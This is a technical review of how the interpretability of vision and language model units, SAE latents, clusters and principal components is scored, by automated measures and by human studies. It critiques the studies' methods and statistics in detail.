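A second experiment tested predictions made in advance. Zimmermann and colleagues computed the MIS for the unrated units of GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 and picked the 42 highest and 42 lowest in each. The highest averaged 0.99 in both networks, and the lowest 0.63 in GoogLeNet and 0.59 in ResNet-50. They then recruited 236 new participants. People did best on the units with the highest MIS, worse on randomly chosen units and worst on those with the lowest. The correlation on the new ratings was 0.85, partly because comparing two extreme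 groups tends to raise a correlation. Human accuracy in each group also came close to the value predicted from the MIS, which is stronger evidence than the correlation.

Rating all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units with human participants would cost about $25,000. Computing the MIS for an average network takes less than an hour on one graphics card, so Zimmermann and colleagues could score hundreds of models. The models' average scores ranged from 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet at the top. More accurate classifiers tended to have lower averages.

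Scores also vary within a network. They start high, fall over the first fifth of the layers, then rise steadily until they drop again in the last tenth. Convolutional and linear layers that are wide relative to the rest of their network score higher. The superposition hypothesis would predict this, since fewer features have to share a unit in a wide layer, but width may also correlate with depth. A dictionary can therefore improve on the units more in some layers than in others.

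### Sparse autoencoder latents

The MIS paper reports in its main text that scores do not differ systematically between a layer's own units and two kinds of SAE. The results in its appendix, which cover two layers, are more mixed.

The first is mixed4b_3x3, a convolutional layer in the middle of GoogLeNet. Its units have an average MIS of 0.912. Zimmermann and colleagues trained ordinary and gated SAEs on this layer, varying the number of latents and the penalty on activity. Gated SAEs compute separately whether a latent is active and how strongly. They gave a better trade-off than ordinary ones between sparsity and how well the reconstructed activations preserved the network's classifications. The two types had similar MIS, and neither scored much higher than the units.

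The units in the second layer, layer2_2_conv2 of a ResNet-50, are less interpretable, with an average MIS of 0.854. Here Zimmermann and colleagues trained only ordinary SAEs, with ten times as many latents as the layer has units. The table gives the results and the average number of active latents for eight strengths of the sparsity penalty.

| Sparsity weight (×10⁻²) | Active latents | Average MIS |
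|---|---|---|
| 1.125 | 233 | 0.892 |
| 2.5 | 138 | 0.908 |
| 3.75 | 99 | 0.916 |
| 5.0 | 75 | 0.915 |
| 6.25 | 60 | 0.919 |
| 7.5 | 49 | 0.918 |
| 8.75 | 41 | 0.922 |
| 10.0 | 35 | 0.918 |

All eight SAEs have a higher MIS than the units, by 0.038 to 0.068. Since the MIS is a predicted probability of answering correctly, the best SAE nearly halves the predicted error rate, from 14.6% to 7.8%. Making the SAEs sparser improves the scores, but hardly at all once fewer than 100 latents are active.

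The GoogLeNet result may partly reflect the limited room for improvement near the top of the scale. But one layer from each network isn't enough to tell whether SAEs help mainly where the units score poorly or whether some other difference between the layers explains the results. The appendix also doesn't give the MIS of a random dictionary of the same size.

The comparison on ResNet-50 could understate the latents' advantage. If the experiment recorded the units after the convolution but before any ReLU, the units were two-ended while the latents were one-ended. One-ended latents get a smaller $D$ than two-ended units whose top examples are equally coherent.

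Sparsity alone does not seem to make a unit easier to understand. In their human study, Zimmermann and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between how few images a unit responds to and how highly people rate its interpretability. If the latents in ResNet-50 really are easier to interpret, this is more likely due to the directions learned in training than to the small number of images that activate each latent.

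### The interpretability index

Klindt and colleagues compared a wider range of directions a year earlier, with an index based on a direction's top five images. The second version of their paper defines it as

$$\mathrm{II}(u) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{j=1}^{M} \sum_{k=1}^{M} \mathrm{sim}(x_j, x_k), \qquad M = 5 .$$

Klindt and colleagues describe this index as the average similarity between pairs of images, but the printed formula divides a sum of 25 terms by 5 instead of 25. If similarity is 1 for two images with the same label and 0 otherwise, five images with one label get an index of 5. The sum also includes each image's similarity to itself. Neither the divisor nor these extra terms affect the ranking of directions, because every direction has five images and an image's similarity to itself is the same for every image. Klindt and colleagues note that the values are in arbitrary units.

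The main similarity measure is LPIPS, which compares the activations that two images produce in several layers of a network such as AlexNet. LPIPS is a distance, so the index presumably uses its negative, which would explain why the published values are below zero.

To check the approach against people, Klindt and colleagues ran a simulated participant through the trials from the human study. It chose the new image that most closely matched any one of the nine top references, ignoring the bottom references. Its agreement with human choices reached an AUC of only 0.71, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, in the early layers of a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet. Agreement was weaker in later layers.

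This check supports the index only indirectly, because it tests the simulated participant. Klindt and colleagues preferred the index for comparing directions because the simulated participant was often right on nearly every trial, which made it unable to distinguish good directions from better ones. They also used a different network, a ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10, whose images are far smaller than ImageNet photographs. The index therefore had no direct human validation on that network, even for units.

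### K-means and its rivals

In an early layer of that network, Klindt and colleagues scored the 256 neurons, along with directions from PCA, independent component analysis, non-negative matrix factorisation, K-means and sparse autoencoders. K-means had the highest average index, −0.0159. The best sparse autoencoder, found by searching over the number of latents and the sparsity penalty, reached −0.0188, which was still better than the neurons. The number of clusters made little difference to the K-means result, and K-means scored higher than the neurons for every layer of the LPIPS network.

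They also split the neurons at the median index and ran K-means separately on the activations of each half. In both halves, the resulting directions scored higher than the neurons, and the two sets of directions scored about equally well. Neurons that are individually hard to interpret can therefore yield directions about as coherent as those from interpretable neurons.

Most simple combinations do worse. For every pair of neurons $a$ and $b$, Klindt and colleagues standardised the two activations, added them and computed

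$$\mathrm{synergy}(a, b) = \mathrm{II}(a + b) - \max\big[\mathrm{II}(a), \mathrm{II}(b)\big] .$$

The synergy was negative for most pairs but positive for a good fraction, and tended to be higher when the two neurons were correlated. A layer of 256 neurons has 32,640 pairs, so some would score well by luck on an index that uses only five images. Neurons with a high index had low maximum synergies, which Klindt and colleagues take as a sign that pairing dilutes an interpretable neuron. Part of this relationship follows from the synergy formula, which subtracts the neuron's own index.

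Klindt and colleagues repeated the forced-choice simulation with three measures of similarity: average colour, LPIPS and the image's label. They also made the task harder by drawing the images from the middle of the ranking. K-means directions beat neurons on all three measures and at every level of difficulty. Their lead was largest for colour and smallest for labels.

Much of the improvement in this layer therefore seems to come from grouping images by colour. When Klindt and colleagues arranged the top images on a map by LPIPS similarity, colour shaped the layout more than category did. People would easily recognise a set of green pictures, so a high score for such a direction may well be deserved. But the result provides little evidence about whether clusters would separate objects or other abstract concepts in a later layer, where the index is less reliable.

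Brain recordings show a related pattern. In data from 449 sites in monkey visual cortex, K-means found clusters for faces, keyboard keys and round objects, and these were more predictable than single sites. In human brain scans, clusters tended to have the largest advantage for colour in early visual areas and for labels in higher ones. K-means apparently finds whatever kind of similarity an area or layer encodes most strongly.

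### Whether the scores carry over

Both measures were validated only on units, so they could still overrate directions selected by another method. Suppose a score is the sum of the coherence that people see and an error, and that the two are independent across units. If the score's correlation with human judgement is 0.50, as it was for the LPIPS version of the MIS, the error accounts for 75% of the score's variance. A method that picks directions with errors one standard deviation above average would then raise the score by 0.87 standard deviations without making the images any more coherent to people. With a correlation of 0.80, it would raise the score by 0.60 standard deviations. The true figures are lower because noise in the human ratings causes some of the disagreement, and perhaps nearly all of it for DreamSim. But this limits the errors only for units, and they could be larger for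 other directions.

LPIPS is likely to overrate some K-means clusters. K-means groups images that produce similar activations in one vision network, and LPIPS measures how similar their activations are in another. Two networks trained on photographs may both respond strongly to fine textures that people overlook. A cluster of five images with the same texture would get a good score, even though a person might see them as unrelated. DreamSim reduces this risk because it is fine-tuned on human judgements, but it is also built from vision networks.

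Shared errors cannot explain the whole advantage of K-means, though. K-means also beat the neurons on average colour and labels, neither of which depends on a second network, since colour is computed directly from the pixels and labels come from the dataset.

The larger difficulty is that clustering favours directions with similar top images by construction, whereas nothing in training requires a neuron's top images to lie close together. The index drops sharply for directions halfway between two cluster centres, which Klindt and colleagues present as support for their method. But any successful clustering should produce this drop, because the images nearest to a halfway point come from the edges of two groups and are bound to look less alike. The gap between clusters and neurons also appears in untrained networks.

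Running the human task on other directions would show whether the scores carry over to them. An experimenter could select units, cluster centres and latents that all have an MIS of about 0.9 and measure how often people choose correctly for each type. If people did worse on the cluster centres than on the units, the MIS would overstate how interpretable the cluster centres are, and the size of the difference would give a correction. The test of the easiest and hardest units needed only 236 participants for 168 units, so this experiment should be feasible.

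Scoring another direction takes almost no extra computation, so researchers can search for the directions with the highest MIS. But such a search favours directions on which the score is wrong. Zimmermann and colleagues raise this concern about networks designed to do well on the MIS. It applies at least as much to directions, which are much easier to change than a network.

### Newer scores for vision latents

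Recent studies of vision SAEs have turned to other scores. The monosemanticity score from *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* avoids choosing a fixed number of top images, because some latents respond to many images and others to few. Instead, it takes its activation-weighted average over a large set of images. If $r_n$ is the rescaled activation for image $n$ and $s_{nm}$ the similarity of images $n$ and $m$, one can write it as

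$$\mathrm{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n \neq m} r_n r_m s_{nm}}{\sum_{n \neq m} r_n r_m} .$$

For example, if three images have activations of 1, 0.8 and 0.1, and the first two have a similarity of 0.9 while the other pairs each have 0.2, the score is 0.77. An unweighted average would be 0.43. The formula leaves out each image's similarity to itself, and the score lies between −1 and 1. It applies to any direction once a researcher has decided how to treat negative responses.

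In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) compared this score with one based on written explanations. They trained three types of SAE on three vision models and three image collections, which gave 27 combinations. For the explanation-based score, they divided each image into a grid of 16 squares and had a model caption every square. A language model proposed a concept based on the captions and activations from a latent's top images, then used that concept to predict activations on further images. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

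The two scores were not correlated across the 27 combinations. The combination with the highest explanation-based score (0.43) had a monosemanticity score of 0.001, one of the lowest. The combination with the highest monosemanticity score (0.106) had an explanation-based score of only 0.16. These scores are averages over many latents, so the result shows only that the two measures rank SAEs differently. They might still agree better on the latents within one SAE.

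It is hard to say which score is closer to human judgement here. Chiaburu and colleagues tested the explanation-based score with 16 participants on two latents, one for branches and one for water. Over 14 images, the language model's results correlated with the participants' at 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). The ordinary SAEs were also far from sparse, with about half of all latents active at a time. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) instead compares latents with concepts that people have labelled in the images.

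The monosemanticity scores also seem to depend on the image collection. For all nine pairings of an SAE type with a vision model, the score was highest on CUB, a collection that contains only birds. Bird photographs resemble each other more than arbitrary photographs do, so even a latent that responded at random would get a higher score there. The interpretability index has the same weakness, but the MIS largely avoids it by subtracting the similarity to the bottom references. One could correct the other two scores similarly, by subtracting the average similarity of random image pairs from the same collection.

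Chiaburu and colleagues found only low monosemanticity scores, between 0.0004 and 0.106, compared with roughly 0.1 to 0.6 in the paper that introduced the score. One difference is that they trained their SAEs on small patches of each image, while the original work used one vector for the whole image. A latent for water may respond to a pond behind a heron in one photograph and to waves under a gull in another. If the two photographs look quite different overall, a score that compares whole images would rate the latent poorly even if it detected water perfectly. Comparing only the parts of the images where the latent responds would be a fairer test.

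## Human tests of neurons against learned directions

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, had people judge neurons and learned directions from two image classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16, under the same conditions. They recruited 481 people online for the three experiments in the revised version of March 2026. They call a direction interpretable if people can recognise a common pattern in its top images and find the same pattern in a new image.

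### One dictionary element for each neuron

Colin and colleagues tested 80 neurons per network. For ResNet50, they started from units that already had human ratings from Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel. Their dictionary method, CRAFT, uses non-negative matrix factorisation, which requires non-negative activations, so they replaced each convolutional channel with the matching channel in the next batch normalisation layer and recorded its value after the ReLU. For VGG16, they sampled neurons at random from the ReLU layers. The neurons cover 43 layers of ResNet50 and 11 of VGG16.

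Each neuron got a partner from a small dictionary of its own:

1. Take the 300 images that activate the neuron most strongly.
2. Record the activations of the whole layer on these images.
3. Factorise these activations into ten non-negative directions.
4. Keep the direction that is active most often.

The last step was a compromise. A random choice among the ten could pick an element that only captures noise. Choosing the element that matters most to the network's predictions would favour the dictionary, because nobody had selected the neurons for importance.

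Colin and colleagues preferred this method to sparse autoencoders (SAEs) because SAE training is sensitive to its settings, and because an SAE's decoder directions can have negative entries and so point where no activation can lie after a ReLU. Their choice also makes the comparison between neurons and elements fairer, because the responses of both are never negative.

Participants had to choose between two new images, with nine strongly activating reference images on one side and nine weakly activating ones on the other. For neurons, the strongly activating references came from the top 150 of the 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set, and the weakly activating ones came from the bottom 20. Each participant completed 40 trials, either all with neurons or all with dictionary elements. After checks on practice trials, attention and completion time, 392 participants remained.

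The reported total of 16,835 responses equals 35 for each of the 481 people recruited, so it apparently includes responses from people who failed the checks. Those who passed would have given about 13,700 responses, or a little under 30 for each neuron or element.

Before comparing the scores, Colin and colleagues checked whether the network uses the elements. They multiplied each direction's activation by the gradient of the class score with respect to it, and averaged the result over the 300 images that activate the direction most. In ResNet50, the elements and their partner neurons did not differ significantly in importance. In VGG16, the elements were slightly more important, by 0.4 standard deviations of the paired differences. This makes it unlikely that the dictionary produced directions that look interpretable but are irrelevant to the network's output. However, the gradient only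 describes the effect of small changes, and an element can score as important because a neuron it combines is important.

### Contrast images that give the answer away

The first experiment repeated the earlier human study's procedure on ResNet50. People chose correctly in 78.8% of trials for neurons and 83.5% for dictionary elements. The earlier study found about 83% for neurons, and Colin and colleagues attributed the difference to the slightly different units. Two other changes may have contributed. Their neurons lacked the negative end of the activation range that many convolutional channels have, and their top 150 of 50,000 images were less extreme than the earlier study's top 200 of about a million.

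While examining the trials, they noticed a particular form of the elimination problem. A neuron that detects fish scales might respond most to pictures of fish and least to pictures of dogs. If one of the new images shows a fish and the other a dog, a participant can match the new fish to the earlier fish pictures without noticing the scales. In one of their examples, the weakly activating images show that the neuron does not detect monkeys, but the strongly activating images have no easily named pattern.

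In the second experiment, they tried to remove this shortcut. They looked up the ImageNet labels of the strongly activating references and searched the neuron's 400 least activating images for nine with the same labels. If there weren't enough, they searched again up to four times, using increasingly broad categories from WordNet, a database that arranges words from specific to general. They had to drop only one unit. The third experiment applied the same procedure to VGG16.

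| Network | Contrast images | Neurons | Dictionary elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Unmatched | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet50 | Matched by category | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16 | Matched by category | 77.1% | 81.5% |

Each percentage has a 95% confidence interval of about ±1.5 points, and all three differences are statistically significant. With matching, the gap widened from 4.7 points to 8.9, and people made 37% fewer errors on the elements than on the neurons. The gap should have narrowed if people had done better on the elements only because the shortcut was easier there. Given the confidence intervals, the widening is larger than expected by chance. Most of it comes from the neurons, where accuracy fell by 2.6 points. The 1.6-point rise for the elements is small enough to be noise.

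Colin and colleagues inspected the matched trials by hand and judged the control only partly successful. This is unsurprising given that ImageNet has 1,000 classes. A set of 400 images contains on average 0.4 images of any one class, and fewer of the classes that strongly activate the neuron, so many searches must have ended several steps up the hierarchy. "Canine" is four steps above "beagle", so a search that ended there could match a beagle with a fox, and participants can tell those apart without knowing what the neuron detects.

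### Growth with depth

People also did better on dictionary elements from deeper layers. The correlation between accuracy and relative depth was 0.35 for ResNet50 and 0.38 for VGG16. For neurons, the correlations were 0.09 and 0.24, and neither was significant after correction for multiple tests. Colin and colleagues conclude that the advantage of dictionaries over neurons grows towards the output of the network.

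The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because a significant correlation in one group and an insignificant one in the other do not establish that the two correlations differ. If the groups are treated as independent, the standard test for a difference between correlations gives a $z$ of about 1.7 for ResNet50 and 1.0 for VGG16, both below the usual threshold of 1.96. But the groups are matched in pairs, so a better test would correlate depth with the difference in accuracy within each pair. The trend has the same sign in both networks, which gives it some support. It would also make sense if neurons in later layers combine more unrelated patterns, but the correlations alone cannot confirm that they do.

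### Directions fitted around one neuron

Colin and colleagues fitted a separate dictionary for every neuron, so their result concerns decomposing the images that activate a neuron most strongly. They chose this design because it gives each neuron a natural counterpart for comparison, and they leave dictionaries fitted to full layer activations to future research. A dictionary for the whole layer has to cover all images with one set of directions, whereas the ten elements in each of their dictionaries only had to cover the 300 images that activated one neuron most strongly.

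The design also makes the test easier for the element than for the neuron. Suppose 60% of a neuron's top images show cars and 40% show cats. The neuron's references will mix the two, while the most frequent element may show only cars. People will do better on the element, but they would also need to know about the cats to predict the neuron's response. Testing all the elements that contribute to a neuron, weighted by how much of its activity each one explains, would remove this advantage.

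O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, went further by deriving several vectors from one neuron. They worked mainly with a late, 2,048-channel layer of the image classifier Inception V3 and with 130 images for each ImageNet class. For a given neuron, they took the 100 images that activated it most and measured the Euclidean distances between the layer's activations on those images. To set the number of groups, they used hierarchical clustering, merging nearby images until the remaining groups were further apart than a chosen threshold. They then used k-means to assign the images to that number of groups, and removed outliers and any group with fewer than five images. Finally, they averaged the activation vectors in each remaining group and scaled the result to length one to get a concept vector.

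Neuron 35 responded to apples, to sports scenes and to three images with a net-like pattern. The net group was too small, so the method returned only two vectors, one for apples and one for sports. When O'Mahony and colleagues ranked the dataset by projection onto each vector, the top images showed the expected subject. But filtering had left only 52 of the original 100 images, so the two vectors summarise roughly half of the images that most excite this neuron.

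The number of meanings a neuron has depends partly on the threshold the researcher chooses. At the standard setting, neuron 1's underwater images split into general scenes and scuba divers, but at a higher one they form a single group. O'Mahony and colleagues take this as a hint that concepts vary continuously in the layer.

Eight people, three of them experts in the field, tested concepts from the first eight neurons. In four questions, they looked at images that strongly activated one vector and always found the intruder, which came from another vector of the same neuron or starting point. They also agreed with a proposed label 97% of the time, which fits 31 out of 32 judgements. These results show that the image sets are coherent and easy to tell apart.

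These results do not show how much the vectors improve on the neurons, because nobody took the same test with a neuron's own top images. O'Mahony and colleagues report that the images in a group have a higher cosine with their concept vector than with the neuron's axis. But the concept vector is the average of the group's activation vectors, and such an average will almost always lie closer to the group than a single coordinate axis does. The experiment by Colin and colleagues includes the neuron condition, though for only one direction per neuron.

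### Directions fitted to a whole layer

*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) compares neurons with directions derived from a whole layer. It applies principal component analysis to AlexNet and examines whether people can interpret the components and how much of the layer's activity a few of them capture.

Dey and colleagues ran a user study with 22 participants that did not use top examples. For each principal component or neuron, they chose points along its axis from low to high and found the image patch whose activations were closest to each point. Participants saw this row of patches in the correct order and a shuffled copy, and had to pick the row that changed coherently from left to right. A person who can't tell which row is shuffled has not understood what varies along the axis. On average, participants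 were more accurate for principal components than for neurons in every layer, with the largest differences in the second convolutional layer and the first two fully connected layers.

This task covers the whole range of responses, which is a real advantage over showing the extremes. But the way of choosing patches may favour principal components. The squared distance from an activation vector $x$ to the point $tu$ on an axis of length one is

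$$\lVert x - tu \rVert^2 = (u \cdot x - t)^2 + \big(\lVert x \rVert^2 - (u \cdot x)^2\big).$$

Only the first term depends on the position $t$, while the second measures activity in all other directions. If $u$ carries very little of the layer's variance, the second term dominates, and patches with little activity in other directions will be selected at nearly every position. The row then has hardly any order to detect, even if the neuron's top examples are perfectly coherent. The first term has much more influence along a leading principal component.

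In AlexNet's first fully connected layer, 42 principal components explain 80% of the variance, while reaching the same share with single neurons takes the 2,782 with the highest variance. On average, each of these components explains about 66 times as much variance as each of these neurons. PCA is guaranteed to need fewer directions because it chooses them to explain as much variance as possible, but the size of the difference is an empirical finding about AlexNet.

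Dey and colleagues also removed directions one after another, in order of variance, and measured the network's accuracy on ImageNet. In most layers, removing the leading components reduced accuracy more than removing the same number of high-variance neurons. This is evidence that the components matter to the network, since the later layers could in principle have ignored the directions with the most variance. It is less informative about which basis the network uses, because removing 42 components deletes far more activity than removing 42 neurons. One could control for this by comparing sets of components and neurons that account for the same share of the variance.

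A result on word vectors suggests that other learned directions could be much more interpretable than principal components. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) recounts a 2012 experiment by Murphy and colleagues that re-expressed the same word vectors using either singular value decomposition, a close relative of PCA, or a sparse code without negative values. The two did about equally well at predicting human behaviour and brain activity. When people judged how interpretable the dimensions were, precision was 46.33% for singular value decomposition with 300 dimensions and 92.33% for the sparse code. Word vectors are very different from image classifiers, but the result is a reason to think that PCA's lead over neurons may understate what learned directions can achieve.

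People have also judged directions from SAEs fitted to a whole layer, although without neurons for comparison. In their later study of six vision transformers, Colin and colleagues trained SAEs on each model's final representation, with 3,840 latents for the smallest model and 7,680 for the others. They dropped the forced choice, which participants could answer by ruling out the other image. Instead, participants saw a latent's top images, with heatmaps of where it responds, and a synthetic image optimised to activate it. They then either clicked on the place in a new image where they expected the latent to respond or described what it detects.

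The click score runs from 0 to 1, with 0.5 for a click on a spot whose heatmap value equals the image's average. If the average lies at the 70th percentile of the pixels and a participant clicks on the 94th, the score is

$$0.5 + 0.5 \times \frac{0.94 - 0.70}{1 - 0.70} = 0.9 .$$

The median score was 0.86 for a standard vision transformer trained on labels and 0.71 for DINOv2, a model of the same size trained without labels. People could therefore usually locate what SAE latents detect. Across the six models, those whose latents respond in smaller regions tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

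Adding a neuron condition to this task would give a fairer comparison than the forced choice, provided the scores are adjusted for chance. In the example above, a click on a random pixel would score 0.40 on average, because 70% of the pixels lie below the midpoint. This baseline tends to be lower for more confined responses, so neurons and dictionary elements would need separate baselines if dictionary elements respond in smaller regions.

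### Alignment with the neuron axes

Colin and colleagues also measured how far each dictionary element lies from the nearest thing to a single neuron. For an element $d$ in a layer of $N$ neurons, they compute

$$H(d) = \frac{\sqrt{N} - \lVert d \rVert_1 / \lVert d \rVert_2}{\sqrt{N} - 1},$$

where $\lVert d \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute entries and $\lVert d \rVert_2$ is the ordinary length, and then average over the elements. With four neurons, the element $(1, 0, 0, 0)$ has both norms equal to one and scores 1. The element $(1, 1, 1, 1)$ has a sum of 4 and a length of 2, and scores 0. In between, $(3, 4, 0, 0)$ has a sum of 7 and a length of 5, which gives $(2 - 1.4)/(2 - 1) = 0.6$.

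The average score was 0.40 for ResNet50 and 0.45 for VGG16. An element with equal weight on $m$ neurons and none on the rest has a score of $(\sqrt{N} - \sqrt{m})/(\sqrt{N} - 1)$. In a layer of 256 neurons, 0.40 therefore corresponds to an even spread over 100 neurons, and 0.45 to a spread over about 86. Real elements have a few large weights and many small ones, but by this comparison the elements of both networks mix many neurons, and the difference between the networks is modest.

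The score also depends on layer width. The same even spread over 100 neurons gives 0.58 in a layer of 512. The two networks have different layer widths, which could explain part of the gap.

Colin and colleagues interpret the lower value for ResNet50 as a sign of greater superposition, and suggest that this is why scoring its neurons underestimates how interpretable the network is. In the abstract of the published version, they more cautiously describe the lower alignment as consistent with representations that are more distributed and potentially more superposed. Rotating the axes alone would also lower the score. If their explanation is right, the elements least aligned with a neuron should have the largest lead over their partner neurons, which one could check within each network.

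### Which network is more interpretable

The comparison between the two networks depended on the choice of basis. In the matched experiments, people did better on ResNet50 than on VGG16 when they judged dictionary elements (85.1% against 81.5%). When they judged neurons, they did slightly better on VGG16 (77.1% against 76.2%), but the difference was well within the noise. VGG16 also had the higher average MIS over its units (89.27% against 87.40%).

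For units, the human and automated results rank the networks in the same order, though the human difference is too small to count as confirmation. Colin and colleagues present their dictionary result as contradicting the MIS, but the rankings conflict only when one is based on units and the other on dictionary directions. A ranking based on units measures how well a person can read the network one neuron at a time. That is useful for work with neurons, but it doesn't settle which network has the more understandable representation.

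It is less certain that ResNet50 has the more interpretable dictionary elements. The reported $p$-value of 0.016 comes from a one-sided test, because Colin and colleagues had predicted which way the difference would go. A two-sided test would give about 0.03. The test also treats the participants as a random sample but the selected units as fixed. If accuracy varied between units with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, the difference between two averages over 80 units each would have a standard error of 1.9 points, and a lead of 3.6 points would be of borderline statistical significance.

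Elimination is also a problem when comparing networks. In a later control experiment with unmatched contrast images, the baselines of ResNet-50 and a vision transformer differed by 6.4 points, which is more than ResNet-50's lead over VGG16. Category matching should have reduced the difference in baselines, but it only partly worked. A ranking of networks therefore needs a measured baseline for each one. Comparisons within a network are safer, because the neurons and elements at least come from the same layers and the same image collection.

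### Why people saw an advantage that the MIS mostly missed

For ResNet50, the human results are largely consistent with the MIS paper's measurements, despite that paper's conclusion that SAE latents do not differ systematically from units. In the one ResNet50 layer it tested, latents led units by 3.8 to 6.8 percentage points, close to the 4.7 points found in the most similar human experiment, which used unmatched contrast images. The agreement may be a coincidence, since the first figure comes from a single layer and the second from 43, but it leaves only the GoogLeNet layer, where SAEs brought almost no gain, to be explained.

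Nobody has tested the possible reasons against each other, so any explanation is conjecture. The most likely reason is that the GoogLeNet units already scored close to the maximum MIS, whereas people made errors on 21% to 24% of the trials with neurons, which left the dictionary elements far more room to improve.

The dictionaries also differ in ways that favour the human experiments. Colin and colleagues fitted ten elements to 300 related images and kept the most frequent one. The SAEs had to represent a whole layer, and their average MIS includes latents that may capture little more than noise. Later layers could also have raised the human average, which covers many layers, if the advantage of dictionaries grows with depth. The GoogLeNet layer is in the middle of the network.

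The choice of images may also matter. The earlier human task took its 200 top images from the top 0.02% of a million, while the sample used by Colin and colleagues extended to the top 0.3%. A neuron that responds very strongly to cars and somewhat less to cats could have only cars in the first sample but both in the second. Neurons would then look more coherent in the first sample, and a dictionary would have less to improve. Matching the contrast images by category nearly doubled the human gap, and the MIS does not do this either.

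Finally, the MIS could misjudge learned directions. Computing it on the exact image sets from the human experiments would help test this, and would take little compute because about 320 neurons and elements have human scores. If the MIS reproduced the human gap on those images, the dictionaries, layers and images would be enough to explain the difference between the studies. If it showed a much smaller gap, the problem would lie in the measure.

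## Scores from written explanations in language models

Most interpretability scores for language models rely on a written explanation rather than the similarity of examples. One model reads text that activates a unit and writes a sentence about what the unit responds to. A second model tries to predict the unit's behaviour from that sentence alone. Researchers developed the method for neurons, but it needs only an activation value for each token, so it also works for latents and other directions.

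### Simulation

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 explain neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older language model, and scored the explanations by simulation. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, adapted the procedure to latents and several other kinds of direction:

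1. Record the activation on every token of 50,000 text fragments, each 64 tokens long, and rescale the values to whole numbers from 0 to 10.
2. Show GPT-4 five of the 20 fragments with the strongest activations, with the value for each token, and ask for an explanation.
3. Give GPT-3.5 the explanation and ten other fragments, without their activations, and have it predict the value for each token. Five of the ten contain strong activations, and five are random fragments in which the activation varies.
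4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and true values.

If $a_{st}$ is the true activation of token $t$ in fragment $s$ and $\hat{a}_{st}$ the predicted one, the score is

$$r = \frac{\sum_{s,t} (a_{st} - \bar{a})(\hat{a}_{st} - \bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_{s,t} (a_{st} - \bar{a})^2}\ \sqrt{\sum_{s,t} (\hat{a}_{st} - \bar{\hat{a}})^2}},$$

where the sums and averages run over all 640 tokens of the ten fragments together. One latent in an early layer responded, according to GPT-4, to the letter W and words that begin with it, and scored 0.55. Another, which GPT-4 explained as "actions performed by a subject or object", scored −0.11, so the explanation was of no help in predicting its activations.

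Simulation is expensive because the second model has to predict a value for every token. In 2023 Bricken and colleagues estimated that simulating 100,000 latents on a single context of 4,096 tokens would cost between $12,500 and $25,000.

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* points out that the rescaling in the first step also loses information when a unit has outliers. If a unit's activations lie between 1 and 4 except for one that reaches 50, the outlier becomes 10 and the others become 0 or 1. The score then hardly depends on whether the explanation distinguishes the unit's weaker responses from its stronger ones.

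### Detection and fuzzing

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) introduces two scores that take less compute. In detection, a model reads the explanation and a text, and judges whether the text activates the latent. In fuzzing, some tokens in the text are marked, and the model judges whether they fit the explanation. In an activating text, the marked tokens are ones where the latent fires. The model is prompted to accept a text only if every marked token fits.

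The usual summary of both is balanced accuracy, which gives activating texts (positives) and non-activating texts (negatives) equal weight:

$$\mathrm{BA} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\Pr[\text{yes} \mid \text{positive}] + \Pr[\text{no} \mid \text{negative}]\big).$$

A model that always answers yes scores 0.5. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) instead defines both scores as an AUROC, but the two definitions agree when the model answers only yes or no. If it answers yes to a share $t$ of the positives and a share $f$ of the negatives, both definitions give $(1 + t - f)/2$.

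An explanation can be too broad or too narrow. EleutherAI, a research group that publishes software for these scores, gives the example of a latent that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word *stop*" matches every activating text but also many others, while "*stop* after *don't*" misses some activating texts but produces few false positives. EleutherAI considers simulation biased towards broad explanations, because a simulator that predicts activity on every "stop" can still get a high correlation.

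### Comparisons of latents with neurons

Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual streams of small Pythia models and used simulation to compare their latents with four alternatives: the stream's own coordinates, random directions, principal components and independent components. They scored 150 directions of each type. Latents scored much higher than the alternatives in the early layers, but by layer 4 independent components scored about as well, and in the final layer latents were hardly better than the alternatives. The coordinates scored no higher than random directions. The small advantage that De Varda and colleagues later found for coordinates would be hard to detect with 150 directions.

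A transformer's neurons are in its multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the parts of each layer that apply a nonlinearity to each value separately, so the coordinates of the residual stream are not neurons. When Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs on MLP activations, many of the latents were more interpretable than the neurons, but many others were never active. In some SAEs with twice as many latents as neurons, fewer than half of the latents were active enough to score.

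Dictionaries with half as many latents as the residual stream has dimensions scored about as well as larger ones. The higher scores therefore do not require more directions than dimensions, so they are weak evidence for superposition.

Bricken and colleagues compared latents with the neurons of the same MLP in their one-layer model. One of the authors rated 162 latents and neurons without being told which were which. They concluded that latents are a more monosemantic unit of analysis than neurons. The blinding was probably imperfect, because a latent that is inactive on most text looks different from a neuron that is often active. With only one rater, agreement between raters could not be measured.

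Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, extended the comparison to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. They compared 100 MLP neurons with 100 latents drawn at random from a dictionary of about a million. Claude 3 Opus explained each one and used the explanation to predict its activations on held-out text. The latents scored significantly higher on average. In a second test, Claude 3 Opus rated how well activating texts matched the explanation, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). Latents again scored higher than neurons from the previous layer.

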